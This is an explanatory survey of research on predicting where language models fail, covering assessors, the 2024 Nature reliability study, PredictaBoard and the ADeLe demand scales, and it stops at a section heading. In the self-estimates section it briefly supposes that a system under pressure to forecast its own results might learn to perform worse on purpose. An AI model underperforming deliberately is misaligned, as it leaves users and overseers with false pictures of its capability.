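Users already avoid requests they expect an AI system to handle badly, but the evidence suggests that people predict these failures poorly. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an online game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which players barely beat random guessing when forecasting whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly. It also cites work that found people overestimate how well a model will do after seeing some of its earlier answers, especially when the model is large and mistakes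 have serious consequences.

The system can also estimate its own chance of success, for instance from the probabilities it assigns to its words. A third option is an assessor, a separate model trained on the system's past results. In 2022 Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and others compared these two approaches on data wrangling, the work of putting messy data into a standard format. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives their Brier scores for four versions of GPT-3, where lower is better:

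| Version of GPT-3 | Accuracy | Self-estimate | Assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada, 350 million parameters | 52.4% | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Babbage, 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| Curie, 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Davinci, 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.096 | 0.125 |

Always forecasting a version's average accuracy would have scored between about 0.21 and 0.25, so both methods were much better than this baseline at predicting where the models failed. The self-estimates were slightly better than the assessor's forecasts, but a user has to run the model to get one. The assessor, a small program that used simple features of the request and the model, could reject a request before anyone paid to run GPT-3.

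The experimenters rejected every request for which the assessor predicted less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, and accuracy on the remaining requests rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. These figures imply that the experimenters rejected about a fifth of all requests and that about 4% of those would have succeeded. The assessor therefore somewhat underestimated the chance of success on the hardest requests, though it was still very useful. The improvement was also partly due to the data, which included many nearly hopeless requests.

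Self-estimates have other weaknesses. OpenAI reported in 2023 that training a model on human preferences made its confidence much less accurate. A system under pressure to forecast its own results well might also learn to perform worse, since guaranteed failure is easy to forecast. A model may also be unable to detect some of its own errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models' word-by-word probabilities with those of a stronger model. The share of the squared error that a model could not detect from its own uncertainty grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

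Self-estimates matter most for agents, which can do damage before anyone checks their work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several aspects of reliability, including how well agents' stated confidence matched their results and whether they behaved the same way on repeated runs. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers concluded that consistency and predictability most needed research.

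### The 2024 Nature study

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) provided the group's best-known evidence on how well people predict where a system will fail. The researchers tested three families of language models: OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of scientists. The GPT models ranged from an early, small version of GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023). The researchers used thousands of questions on addition, anagrams, geography, basic and advanced science, and transformations such as putting a list in alphabetical order, and ranked the questions by how difficult people found them.

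The models did worse on questions that people found harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. Newer models improved mainly on hard questions. According to the news release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, from the Universitat Politècnica de València, there was therefore no "safe zone" of easy tasks where a user could trust a model completely. Newer models were also much less likely to give non-answers such as "I don't know", and non-answers were no more common on hard questions than on easy ones. The wording of a prompt also affected the results, and wording that worked on hard questions could still produce wrong answers on easy ones.

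"Less reliable" in the title has a particular meaning. Nature's news report, which OODA Loop quotes, explains that wrong answers made up a growing fraction of all the responses that were not accurate. Two invented models show what this measure does and does not capture:

| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 30 | 70 |
| Avoided | 50 | 3 |
| Wrong | 20 | 27 |
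| Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not right | 29% | 90% |
| Wrong, as a share of all answers given | 40% | 28% |

The newer model is less reliable by the study's definition because it hardly ever warns the user that a question is beyond it. It also gives more wrong answers in total. But a user who believed every answer would be misled by 28% of the newer model's answers, compared with 40% of the older model's. The study's title is therefore fair only to someone who cares more about warnings than about the accuracy of the answers a model does give.

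Warnings matter more because people often miss the errors themselves. Volunteers in the study who judged whether the models' answers were correct typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*. They could recognise that a question was hard but still often accepted a wrong answer to it, even though they could say they were unsure.

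*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that the models in the study were predictable in the formal sense, since people's ratings of difficulty predicted their success quite well. It concludes that people were failing to use information they already had. A predictor could use those ratings to warn users or to tell a model when to decline. The paper also suggests training models with a heavier penalty for errors on easy tasks, so that they fail where people expect them to.

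### Criticism, and whether newer models show the pattern

The study was out of date when it appeared. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out that Nature had received it in June 2023 and published it fifteen months later. He tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, a new OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. His comments appeared in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). In the same collection, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who studies AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams and long additions are unusually hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Josep Curto, also of the Open University of Catalonia, noted that the people in the study were not subject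 experts.

To address the question of newer models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. In one, o1-preview unscrambled the letters of "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the letters of "yummy". In others, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds on very hard questions and then gave wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. The researchers call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the newer models still made such errors, but not how often. Haya's test doesn't show how often either, so the two don't conflict.

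Later research has found parts of the pattern in newer models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that wrong answer keys had been hiding real failures, and that leading models still made mistakes on elementary mathematics word problems. In 2026 Kim, Gu and colleagues generated variations of school mathematics problems and found that the failures of three capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were systematic. This is encouraging for prediction, because an assessor cannot learn to predict random failures. By sampling the variations most likely to cause failure, the team could estimate a rare failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs.

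Models are also still sensitive to wording, though stronger models are much less so. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure of whether a model consistently follows closely related instructions. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter measure, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

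None of these studies repeated the 2024 design, which used human ratings of difficulty and counted avoided questions, on the leading models of 2026. The finding that models rarely decline has the least later support, since it rests on examples the authors chose. The broader claim that scale makes models less reliable should be read as describing models up to GPT-4.

### PredictaBoard

Developers compete for the highest benchmark score, and that competition doesn't reward models for failing predictably. PredictaBoard scores a language model and an assessor as a pair, so a team can do better by improving either one. The assessor may use the question and the model's internal activity while the model reads it, but not the model's answer. This rule avoids running the model on questions it is very unlikely to get right and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from fooling the assessor.

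The main measure, the predictably valid region, is a practical version of the validity envelope. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 10%. The evaluator then ranks the questions by the assessor's forecasts and finds the largest share the model can accept, starting from the top, while keeping its errors within that rate. An invented model that gets 75 of 100 questions right illustrates the method:

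| Assessor's forecast | Questions | Right | Accuracy if the model accepts this group and all those above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 85% | 40 | 34 | 88% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 84% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 75% |

Even a fairly good assessor can leave a strict user with few questions they can accept. The forecasts in this example are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.77. A user who tolerates 20% errors can accept 80 questions, but one who tolerates 10% can accept only 20.

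The real assessors were weaker. Pacchiardi and colleagues took the results of 38 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and added three versions of GPT-4o, so the project depended on the kind of data release that the 2023 Science article had called for. They trained assessors on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Each assessor worked from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. They combined four kinds of embedding with three kinds of classifier for each of the 41 models, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

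Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than a trivial baseline, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The top model-assessor pairs had reasonably large valid regions at 20% tolerable error, but that threshold is lenient when the best model already gets 75% right. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and were close to zero for every pair below 5%, which limits the pairs' use where a single failure could be catastrophic. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so no pair was best for every user.

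The same assessors performed even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult questions unlike those in the training data. This out-of-distribution test is closer to real use, because people rarely limit their requests to the subjects of a benchmark.

The assessors with the highest AUROC were all predicting the performance of accurate models, which is evidence against the idea that better models are harder to predict. For weak models, assessors with the richest embeddings did worse than those with the crudest, which suggests that the richer embeddings led them to overfit the training data. If a weak model mostly guesses among ten options, its successes have no pattern for an assessor to learn.

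For the best pair at 20% tolerable error, which used GPT-4o, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the five wrong answers to which the assessor gave the highest confidence and the five right answers to which it gave the lowest. The wrong answers were to short questions that often looked easy, and the right answers were to very long ones, many about law or engineering. The researchers concluded that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and the model was at fault. But an assessor that treated length as a sign of difficulty would make the same mistakes, and ten examples are too few to show which explanation is right.

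### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

An assessor for one model is little help when the developer replaces that model a few months later. To train another, someone has to run the new model on thousands of questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduced this cost by reusing the results of older models:

1. Choose about 100 reference questions that the older models have already answered.
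2. Train one general assessor on the older models' results. For each result, its inputs are features of the question and the model's pattern of right and wrong answers on the reference set.
3. Run the new model on the reference questions only.
4. Give the assessor this pattern and a new question, and it returns the new model's chance of success.

The forecast doesn't require the correct answer to the new question. In many of the best set-ups, the features were measures of how similar the new question was to each reference question. A model that had answered similar reference questions correctly would get a higher predicted chance of answering the new one correctly.

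The researchers tested the method on two collections of questions. The first had 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a shortened version of the Stanford benchmark suite, with results for 30 models. The second was KindsOfReasoning, 37,529 questions that they assembled from 22 existing datasets and gave to 14 OpenAI models. They released all of those models' outputs. To make the test hard, they trained the method on results from models up to GPT-3.5 and then used it to predict how four versions of GPT-4 would perform.

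On questions of the same kinds as those in the training data, the general assessor was only slightly worse than an assessor built for the new model alone. For KindsOfReasoning, the specialised assessor needed the new model's results on about 26,000 questions, some 260 times as many as the general assessor needed. Picking the reference questions at random worked about as well as sophisticated methods, including one based on item response theory, and using more than about 100 brought little improvement.

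Predictions usually got worse out of distribution, when the experimenters held out whole types of task such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, and no method, including this one, was consistently best. On some of these tests even the specialised assessors did poorly, despite having the new model's full results on the other tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict.

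Their results fit another explanation at least as well. On unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI's embeddings often did worse than much simpler ones, which suggests that the richer features made the assessor too dependent on the subjects it trained on. An embedding mainly captures what a question is about, and two questions on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. After PredictaBoard, whose assessors also relied on embeddings, the group built assessors that used ratings of each question's demands.

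## General scales for tasks and models, 2025 to 2026

To tell hard questions from easy ones on the same subject, Zhou and colleagues rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities. They then used models' results to place the models on the same 18 scales. They released the work as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in Nature on 1 April 2026. With their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), an expert no longer has to design a measurement layout for each kind of task. Its ratings predicted success on individual questions better than embeddings did, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

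### The 18 scales

Each scale has a rubric, or marking guide. It describes the ability and six levels of demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks for each level.

| Group | Scales |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
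| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reproduces some of the examples. On the spatial scale, copying text from one document to another is level 0. Picturing a ball's flight in a mild wind and predicting where it will land is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. According to the post, the levels for most kinds of knowledge follow the stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

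Every question has a level on every scale. In a well-known test of beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The group wanted a given level to mean a comparable demand on every scale, which was not possible for letter series and mazes under the early theory. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer correctly at each level as at the level below, though the group had not yet checked this against people's results.

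Atypicality and volume measure sources of difficulty that have little to do with ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the web, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as a single question require no more mathematical skill than one, but a system that gets 95% of additions right will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

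A separate score, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for a good open-ended one.

### Rating 16,108 questions

Zhou and colleagues took most of their questions from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. They wanted tests that GPT-4-level models scored below 75% on, with clear right answers that a program could check. They chose 20 benchmarks containing 63 tasks and sampled up to 500 questions from each task, for a total of 21,996 questions.

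They then removed the questions that GPT-4o rated worst for a wrong answer key, subjectivity or ambiguity. A person checked 50 of the answer keys that GPT-4o had flagged as wrong, and agreed that 32% were wrong, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for the rest, so the filter probably removed some sound questions too. They also dropped questions on which two marking models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

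This left 16,108 questions, about a third of them from MMLU-Pro. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's web page, lists 16,308 because its subtotal for MMLU-Pro is 200 too high. The counts for the individual tasks add up to 16,108, and multiplying that by 18 scales gives the 289,944 ratings reported in the preprint.

GPT-4o produced those ratings. It received one question and one rubric at a time, reasoned step by step, and then gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. To check the ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale. Three people rated each question, then settled their larger differences by discussion.

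They measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Agreement among the people's first ratings averaged 0.83. Agreement between their settled ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied-science knowledge.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83 under the usual formula. So GPT-4o could be a level off on most questions and still reach 0.86. Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but a consistent bias would shift a whole scale.

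In the Nature supplement, Zhou and colleagues examined the largest disagreements and reported only cases in which GPT-4o had rated the demand too high. For example, it assigned level 4 for applied-science knowledge to a question about the results of fertilisation, which the people had rated 0. The ratings do not depend heavily on the annotator, since another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the people almost as well (0.83). Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions also made little difference to GPT-4o's ratings.

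### From ratings to an ability

The cleanest way to measure knowledge of natural science would be to use questions that require nothing else, but very few exist. Testing every combination of levels is also out of the question, because six levels on 19 dimensions give about 600 trillion combinations. Zhou and colleagues settled on a compromise:

1. Run the model on every question and mark its answers.
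2. For each level of a scale, keep only the questions at that level that are no higher on any other scale, and calculate the model's success rate on them.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve to these success rates. Every level with at least 100 questions has equal weight, and the fit assumes that success drops to zero by level 20.
4. Read off the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability on that scale.

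The second step removes some misleading failures. For example, one medical question is level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for applied-science knowledge. A model that fails it may lack the medical knowledge, so the question doesn't count towards the curve for identifying relevant information.

Their worked example is the natural-science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. The selection rule leaves 3,785 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model gets 62% of them right, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3.

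Zhou and colleagues then ask what would happen if someone made the test harder by repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times. The average would fall below 40%. Assuming a success rate of 38% at level 5, which fits their figures, the average falls like this:

| Copies of each level-5 question | Average score | Success at level 5 | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 58% | 38% | 4.3 |
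| 10 | 47% | 38% | 4.3 |
| 500 | 38% | 38% | 4.3 |

The extra copies add questions at level 5 but do not change the model's success rate there, and the curve depends only on the success rate at each level. Real additions to a test can change the success rate. For example, new science questions that were also at level 5 for logic and volume could lower the rate at that level, and therefore the ability estimate.

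The fourth step needs an adjustment for weak models. If a model mostly fails even the least demanding questions, its curve might cross 50% at a level below zero, and a negative ability makes no sense on a scale where zero means no demand. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For strong models, this is practically the same as the crossing point.

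None of these steps uses another model's results, so testing a new model leaves every existing profile unchanged. Adding a model can change the results of item response theory and of factor analysis, which infers hidden abilities from how scores rise and fall together across a group of models. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models in the group have, or that all of them lack, because such an ability doesn't explain differences between their scores. In 2023, Burnell and others found three factors behind language models' scores, while David Ilić found only one.

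ADeLe still depends on a single model, the annotator, to rate questions. If a future version used an annotator that rated them half a level higher, every ability score would rise by about half a level.

### What the benchmarks demand

The ratings show what a benchmark requires even before any model is tested on it. Zhou and colleagues looked for sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark is sensitive if it covers a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specific if its demands on other abilities don't also vary widely.

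The ADeLe Team gave validity scores to 14 of the benchmarks. The scores seem to be the number of abilities that a benchmark both should and does measure, as a percentage of all those it either should or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Omni-MATH, which uses olympiad problems, scored 33%, and ChemLLMBench scored 25%. MMLU-Pro and a mathematics benchmark from the LiveBench collection each scored 17%, and the other nine scored zero.

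One of the nine uses questions from a civil service examination. Its designers describe it as a test of logical reasoning, but the questions also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a model could fail them for many reasons besides poor logical reasoning.

A benchmark can require logic in every question and still score zero if the questions are all at about the same level, because it then can't separate good reasoners from better ones. Three of the nine benchmarks test reasoning about time, for which ADeLe has no scale, so the team had to express the designers' aims in terms of other abilities. The ratings support the conclusion that many benchmarks mix several abilities or cover only a few levels of the one they are named for. They give less support to Cambridge Judge Business School's broader summary that current benchmarks don't measure what they claim to.

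The ratings also help with the dispute over whether language models can reason. In the Nature supplement, Zhou and colleagues examined 12 "reasoning" benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue for either side. Most questions in MATH-500, which developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, are at levels 2 and 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning. The six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which models did poorly, are at levels 4 and 5.

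Results from the same model can therefore support both sides. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, another olympiad benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard part. The easy questions cluster around level 3 for the two kinds of reasoning, and many more of the hard ones are at level 4. The score drops so much because the model's ability lies between those levels, where its curve is steepest. On a logistic curve, the same increase in difficulty would lower a much stronger model's score from 99% to 90% and a much weaker one's from 8% to under 1%.

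Some drops in score have other causes. RIMO, a benchmark based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, has one part with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its designers attributed lower scores on the proofs to weaker mathematical reasoning. But the proofs also require much more verbal expression, and a grading model marks them step by step and stops at the first error.

Cambridge Judge Business School summarizes the findings as showing that AI can reason, but only to a point. This reasonably explains why the test results conflict. It doesn't settle whether a model's internal process counts as reasoning, because the scales measure success on questions that appear to require reasoning, regardless of how the model answers them.

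### How the models differ

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning their developers trained small models on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Family | Models, with percentage of all questions correct |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 (10.2), Davinci-002 (15.7), GPT-3.5 Turbo (41.4), GPT-4o (71.3), o1-mini (77.0), o1 (84.3) |
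| Meta's Llama 3, by parameters | 1 billion (21.6), 3 billion (37.8), 11 billion (46.3), 90 billion (64.5), 405 billion (68.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, by parameters | 1.5 billion (35.3), 7 billion (55.5), 14 billion (69.8), 32 billion (74.8) |

The models' profiles differ in ways that these averages don't show. Scores on the knowledge scales mainly followed model size, with the largest models scoring high and the small and distilled ones low. This pattern holds best within a model family. Davinci-002, with 175 billion parameters, got fewer questions right than the Llama model with 1 billion, but it is an old model that was not trained to follow instructions.

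The o1 and distilled DeepSeek reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning, and also on identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

The result for other minds surprised Zhou and colleagues. They suggest that such questions require a model to separate what is true from what a character believes, and that long chains of thought may help with this. But they urge caution because only about 300 questions contributed to that curve.

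It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the chains of thought. The experimenters told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but cut them off at 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. The two groups also differed in their training and, outside OpenAI, in the models they were built on. Isolating the effect would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in how long they can reason.

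Distillation seemed to work less well for spatial and physical reasoning, on which the smaller DeepSeek models struggled. Increasing model size also had diminishing returns. The Llama models improved only slightly on nearly every scale between 90 and 405 billion parameters, as did the DeepSeek models between 14 and 32 billion.

Zhou and colleagues argue that ability scales show this levelling-off more reliably than averages, which flatten anyway as they approach 100%. They are right in principle, but the test has few questions at the top of some scales. At level 5, it has only 19 questions for attention and 13 for modelling other minds, so small gains among the strongest models would be hard to detect.

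### Profiles of newer models

The strongest model in the original study was o1, from December 2024, which the experimenters ran at its "low" reasoning setting. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature paper, also mentions gains for GPT-5, released in 2025. The post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses profiles of 21 models, some from additional experiments, but none of Anthropic's Claude models. The leading models of 2026 do not appear to have published profiles.

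Testing them would take fairly little compute. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions with nearly identical ratings, and the remaining 6,179 gave almost the same profiles for the original 15 models.

The questions have become too easy, which is a harder problem. According to the post, at least one model has passed level 5 in every group of abilities, but no question has a rating above 5, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. If a model succeeds on 95% of level-5 questions, one plausible curve for its success rate falls to 50% at level 8 and a flatter one at level 12. The choice between them depends on small differences in success on easier questions and on the assumption that success reaches zero by level 20.

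Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to 10+, that annotators would apply only to questions already rated 5+. This would leave the lower levels unchanged, so old and new profiles would stay comparable. It would also require finding questions hard enough for the new levels.

The current questions are also text-only, and the models answer them without tools. ADeLe has no scale yet for the demands of working as an agent, such as navigating a computer network or recovering from a mistake halfway through a long task. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build versions for newer models and agents.

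## How well the general scales predict, and what they measure

Zhou and colleagues tested their scales by predicting whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. The demand ratings predicted success on familiar kinds of question as well as a method that needs far more computation, and they did better than that method on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings clearly carry information about difficulty, but it is much less certain that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities.

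### The prediction experiment

Zhou and colleagues built a separate assessor for each model. Each was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its only inputs were each question's 18 demand ratings and unguessability score. They compared these assessors with two kinds that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used GloVe, an older, word-by-word kind of embedding. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta that they trained further to predict success.

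They ran three tests. In the first, they split the questions into ten parts and predicted each part after training on the other nine, so the assessor had usually seen other questions from the same task. In the second, they held out whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. More accurate models count for more in the averages.

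| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The AUROCs for the ratings are almost the same in the Nature version, at 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. Two captions in its supplement label 0.811 as the result for unseen benchmarks and 0.747 as the result for unseen tasks. This is probably a mistake, because the supplement's other tables follow the preprint's order.

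The embeddings were a weak baseline and did worse than chance on unseen benchmarks, so the fine-tuned Llama is the better comparison. The ratings were no better than Llama at ranking on familiar tasks and modestly better on unseen benchmarks, but their predictions were much better calibrated on both. Training with the ratings took four seconds per model on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama, although getting the ratings from GPT-4o first cost money.

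Some of the advantage may come from GPT-4o itself, which is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama and so may judge difficulty better. The Nature supplement allows a fairer comparison, because Zhou and colleagues also had a Llama model of that size produce the ratings. The AUROCs then fell to 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.76 on unseen tasks, both lower than with fine-tuning. On unseen benchmarks, the ratings were still slightly ahead in AUROC (0.71 against 0.69) and had a much lower calibration error (0.04 against 0.12).

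GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the most predictable of them, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated the tasks, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to GPT-4o rating as hard the tasks it would get wrong. The differences between GPT-4o's ratings and people's also had little overall relation to its failures. The correlation averaged −0.06, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales.

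### What 0.75 means for one decision

Suppose a model answers 70% of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, and a user has to decide whether to trust it with one question. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a random question the model got right and a random one it got wrong, the assessor would rate the first as more likely to be answered correctly three times in four. The user has only one question and one forecast, so they have no pair to compare.

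Suppose that forecast is perfectly calibrated and the assessor's underlying scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. A typical success would then have a forecast of 79%, and a typical failure 60%. A user who trusted the model whenever the forecast was above 50% would accept both. With an AUROC of 0.84, the two forecasts would be 86% and 46%, so the user would accept only the typical success.

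If the user with the 0.75 assessor were strict enough to stop 27 of the 30 failures in every 100 questions, they would also turn away about 44 of the 70 successes. Of the 29 questions left, 26 would be answered correctly. That could be acceptable if a person can deal with the rejected questions, but not if one wrong answer could be disastrous.

On unseen benchmarks, the predictions separated models' successes from their failures less well, especially for reasoning models. AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.14 for the six reasoning models, including a drop from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 for o1, but by only about 0.05 for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. The calibration error for o1 stayed at about 0.015, so the forecasts of its success were still right on average.

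Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still often succeed at level 5. If they are right, predicting how the leading models of 2026 perform would require harder questions than the current set contains. They also expect that training data with a wider mix of demands would make predictions on new benchmarks as accurate as those on familiar tasks, but they have not tested this.

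### How many scales the predictions need

The supplement reports what happens when the assessor gets fewer inputs:

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 values | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
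| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The six dimensions are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. On unseen benchmarks, they rank questions almost as well as the full set does, but their calibration error is higher (0.056, compared with 0.038 for the full set).

The last row is more surprising. For it, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, that single rating ranked questions about as well as the fine-tuned Llama did. General difficulty therefore accounts for a large part of the scales' predictive power on new benchmarks, and the detailed ratings add a smaller but useful amount.

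The other scales still have value, because Zhou and colleagues found that the most useful dimensions differed between model families. Spatial reasoning was among the top five for the DeepSeek models but outside the top ten for Llama. A short list chosen for today's models and benchmarks might therefore work poorly for others. Still, good predictions can't show that these 18 scales are the right ones. The ADeLe Team more or less concedes this, saying that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on it and select the useful dimensions. Not every taxonomy works well, though, since ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known classification of teaching goals, reached only 0.66 on familiar tasks.

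None of the assessors so far uses a model's ability profile. They learn directly from the question ratings and the model's past results. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from the profile alone, with no training:

S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Here a is the model's ability on each scale, d is the question's demand, g is the chance of guessing correctly, and σ is the logistic curve. The number r controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses. At r = 1 the formula is a plain average, and as r falls the weakest ability counts for more. The best reported setting, r = 0.25, gave an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11 on the same questions used to estimate the abilities. The trained assessors scored 0.84 and 0.01 on familiar tasks.

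A model's ability profile can plausibly explain a failure that the formula doesn't confidently predict. In an example from the preprint, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The preprint predicts failure because the second ability falls two levels short. But applying the formula to those four scales, with r = 0.25 and no allowance for guessing, gives a 57% chance of success, because the model's surplus ability on the other three scales offsets the shortfall.

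### Whether the scales measure what they are named for

Zhou and colleagues first point to the good agreement among the five authors who rated a sample of questions, and between those authors and GPT-4o. The authors' first ratings agreed best on attention, verbal comprehension and natural science (0.91) and worst on social science (0.70). They blamed the disagreements on hard questions outside their expertise, misread English words, cultural differences and tiredness. The agreement shows that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not that a question rated level 4 for logic requires logic, because raters who shared a mistaken idea of logic would agree too.

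A more direct check is whether models fail more often as demand rises. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tested each scale on the questions where its rating was the highest or tied for the highest. Success fell with demand on 17 of the 18 scales, and on 14 of them the correlation was stronger than 0.25. The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, and the relation was also weak for social science, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds. They attribute this to thin coverage, which is plausible, since the curve for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions. But until someone adds better questions, the scores on these four scales deserve much less trust than the rest of the profile.

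Another problem is that some scales are highly correlated. Two pairs have correlations above 0.8 across the battery, and both include the learning and abstraction scale, which also correlates closely with critical thinking and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. That is a reasonable test of whether two concepts differ, but an evaluator who wants to measure the abilities separately needs many such questions, and ordinary benchmarks contain few. Prunty and colleagues faced this problem when they combined 16 of the scales into eight.

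The battery is text-only and involves no tools, so it doesn't test whether a logical reasoning score that is sound for exam questions also predicts how well a model reasons 50 steps into a job on a computer.

### Factor analysis and single-number indices

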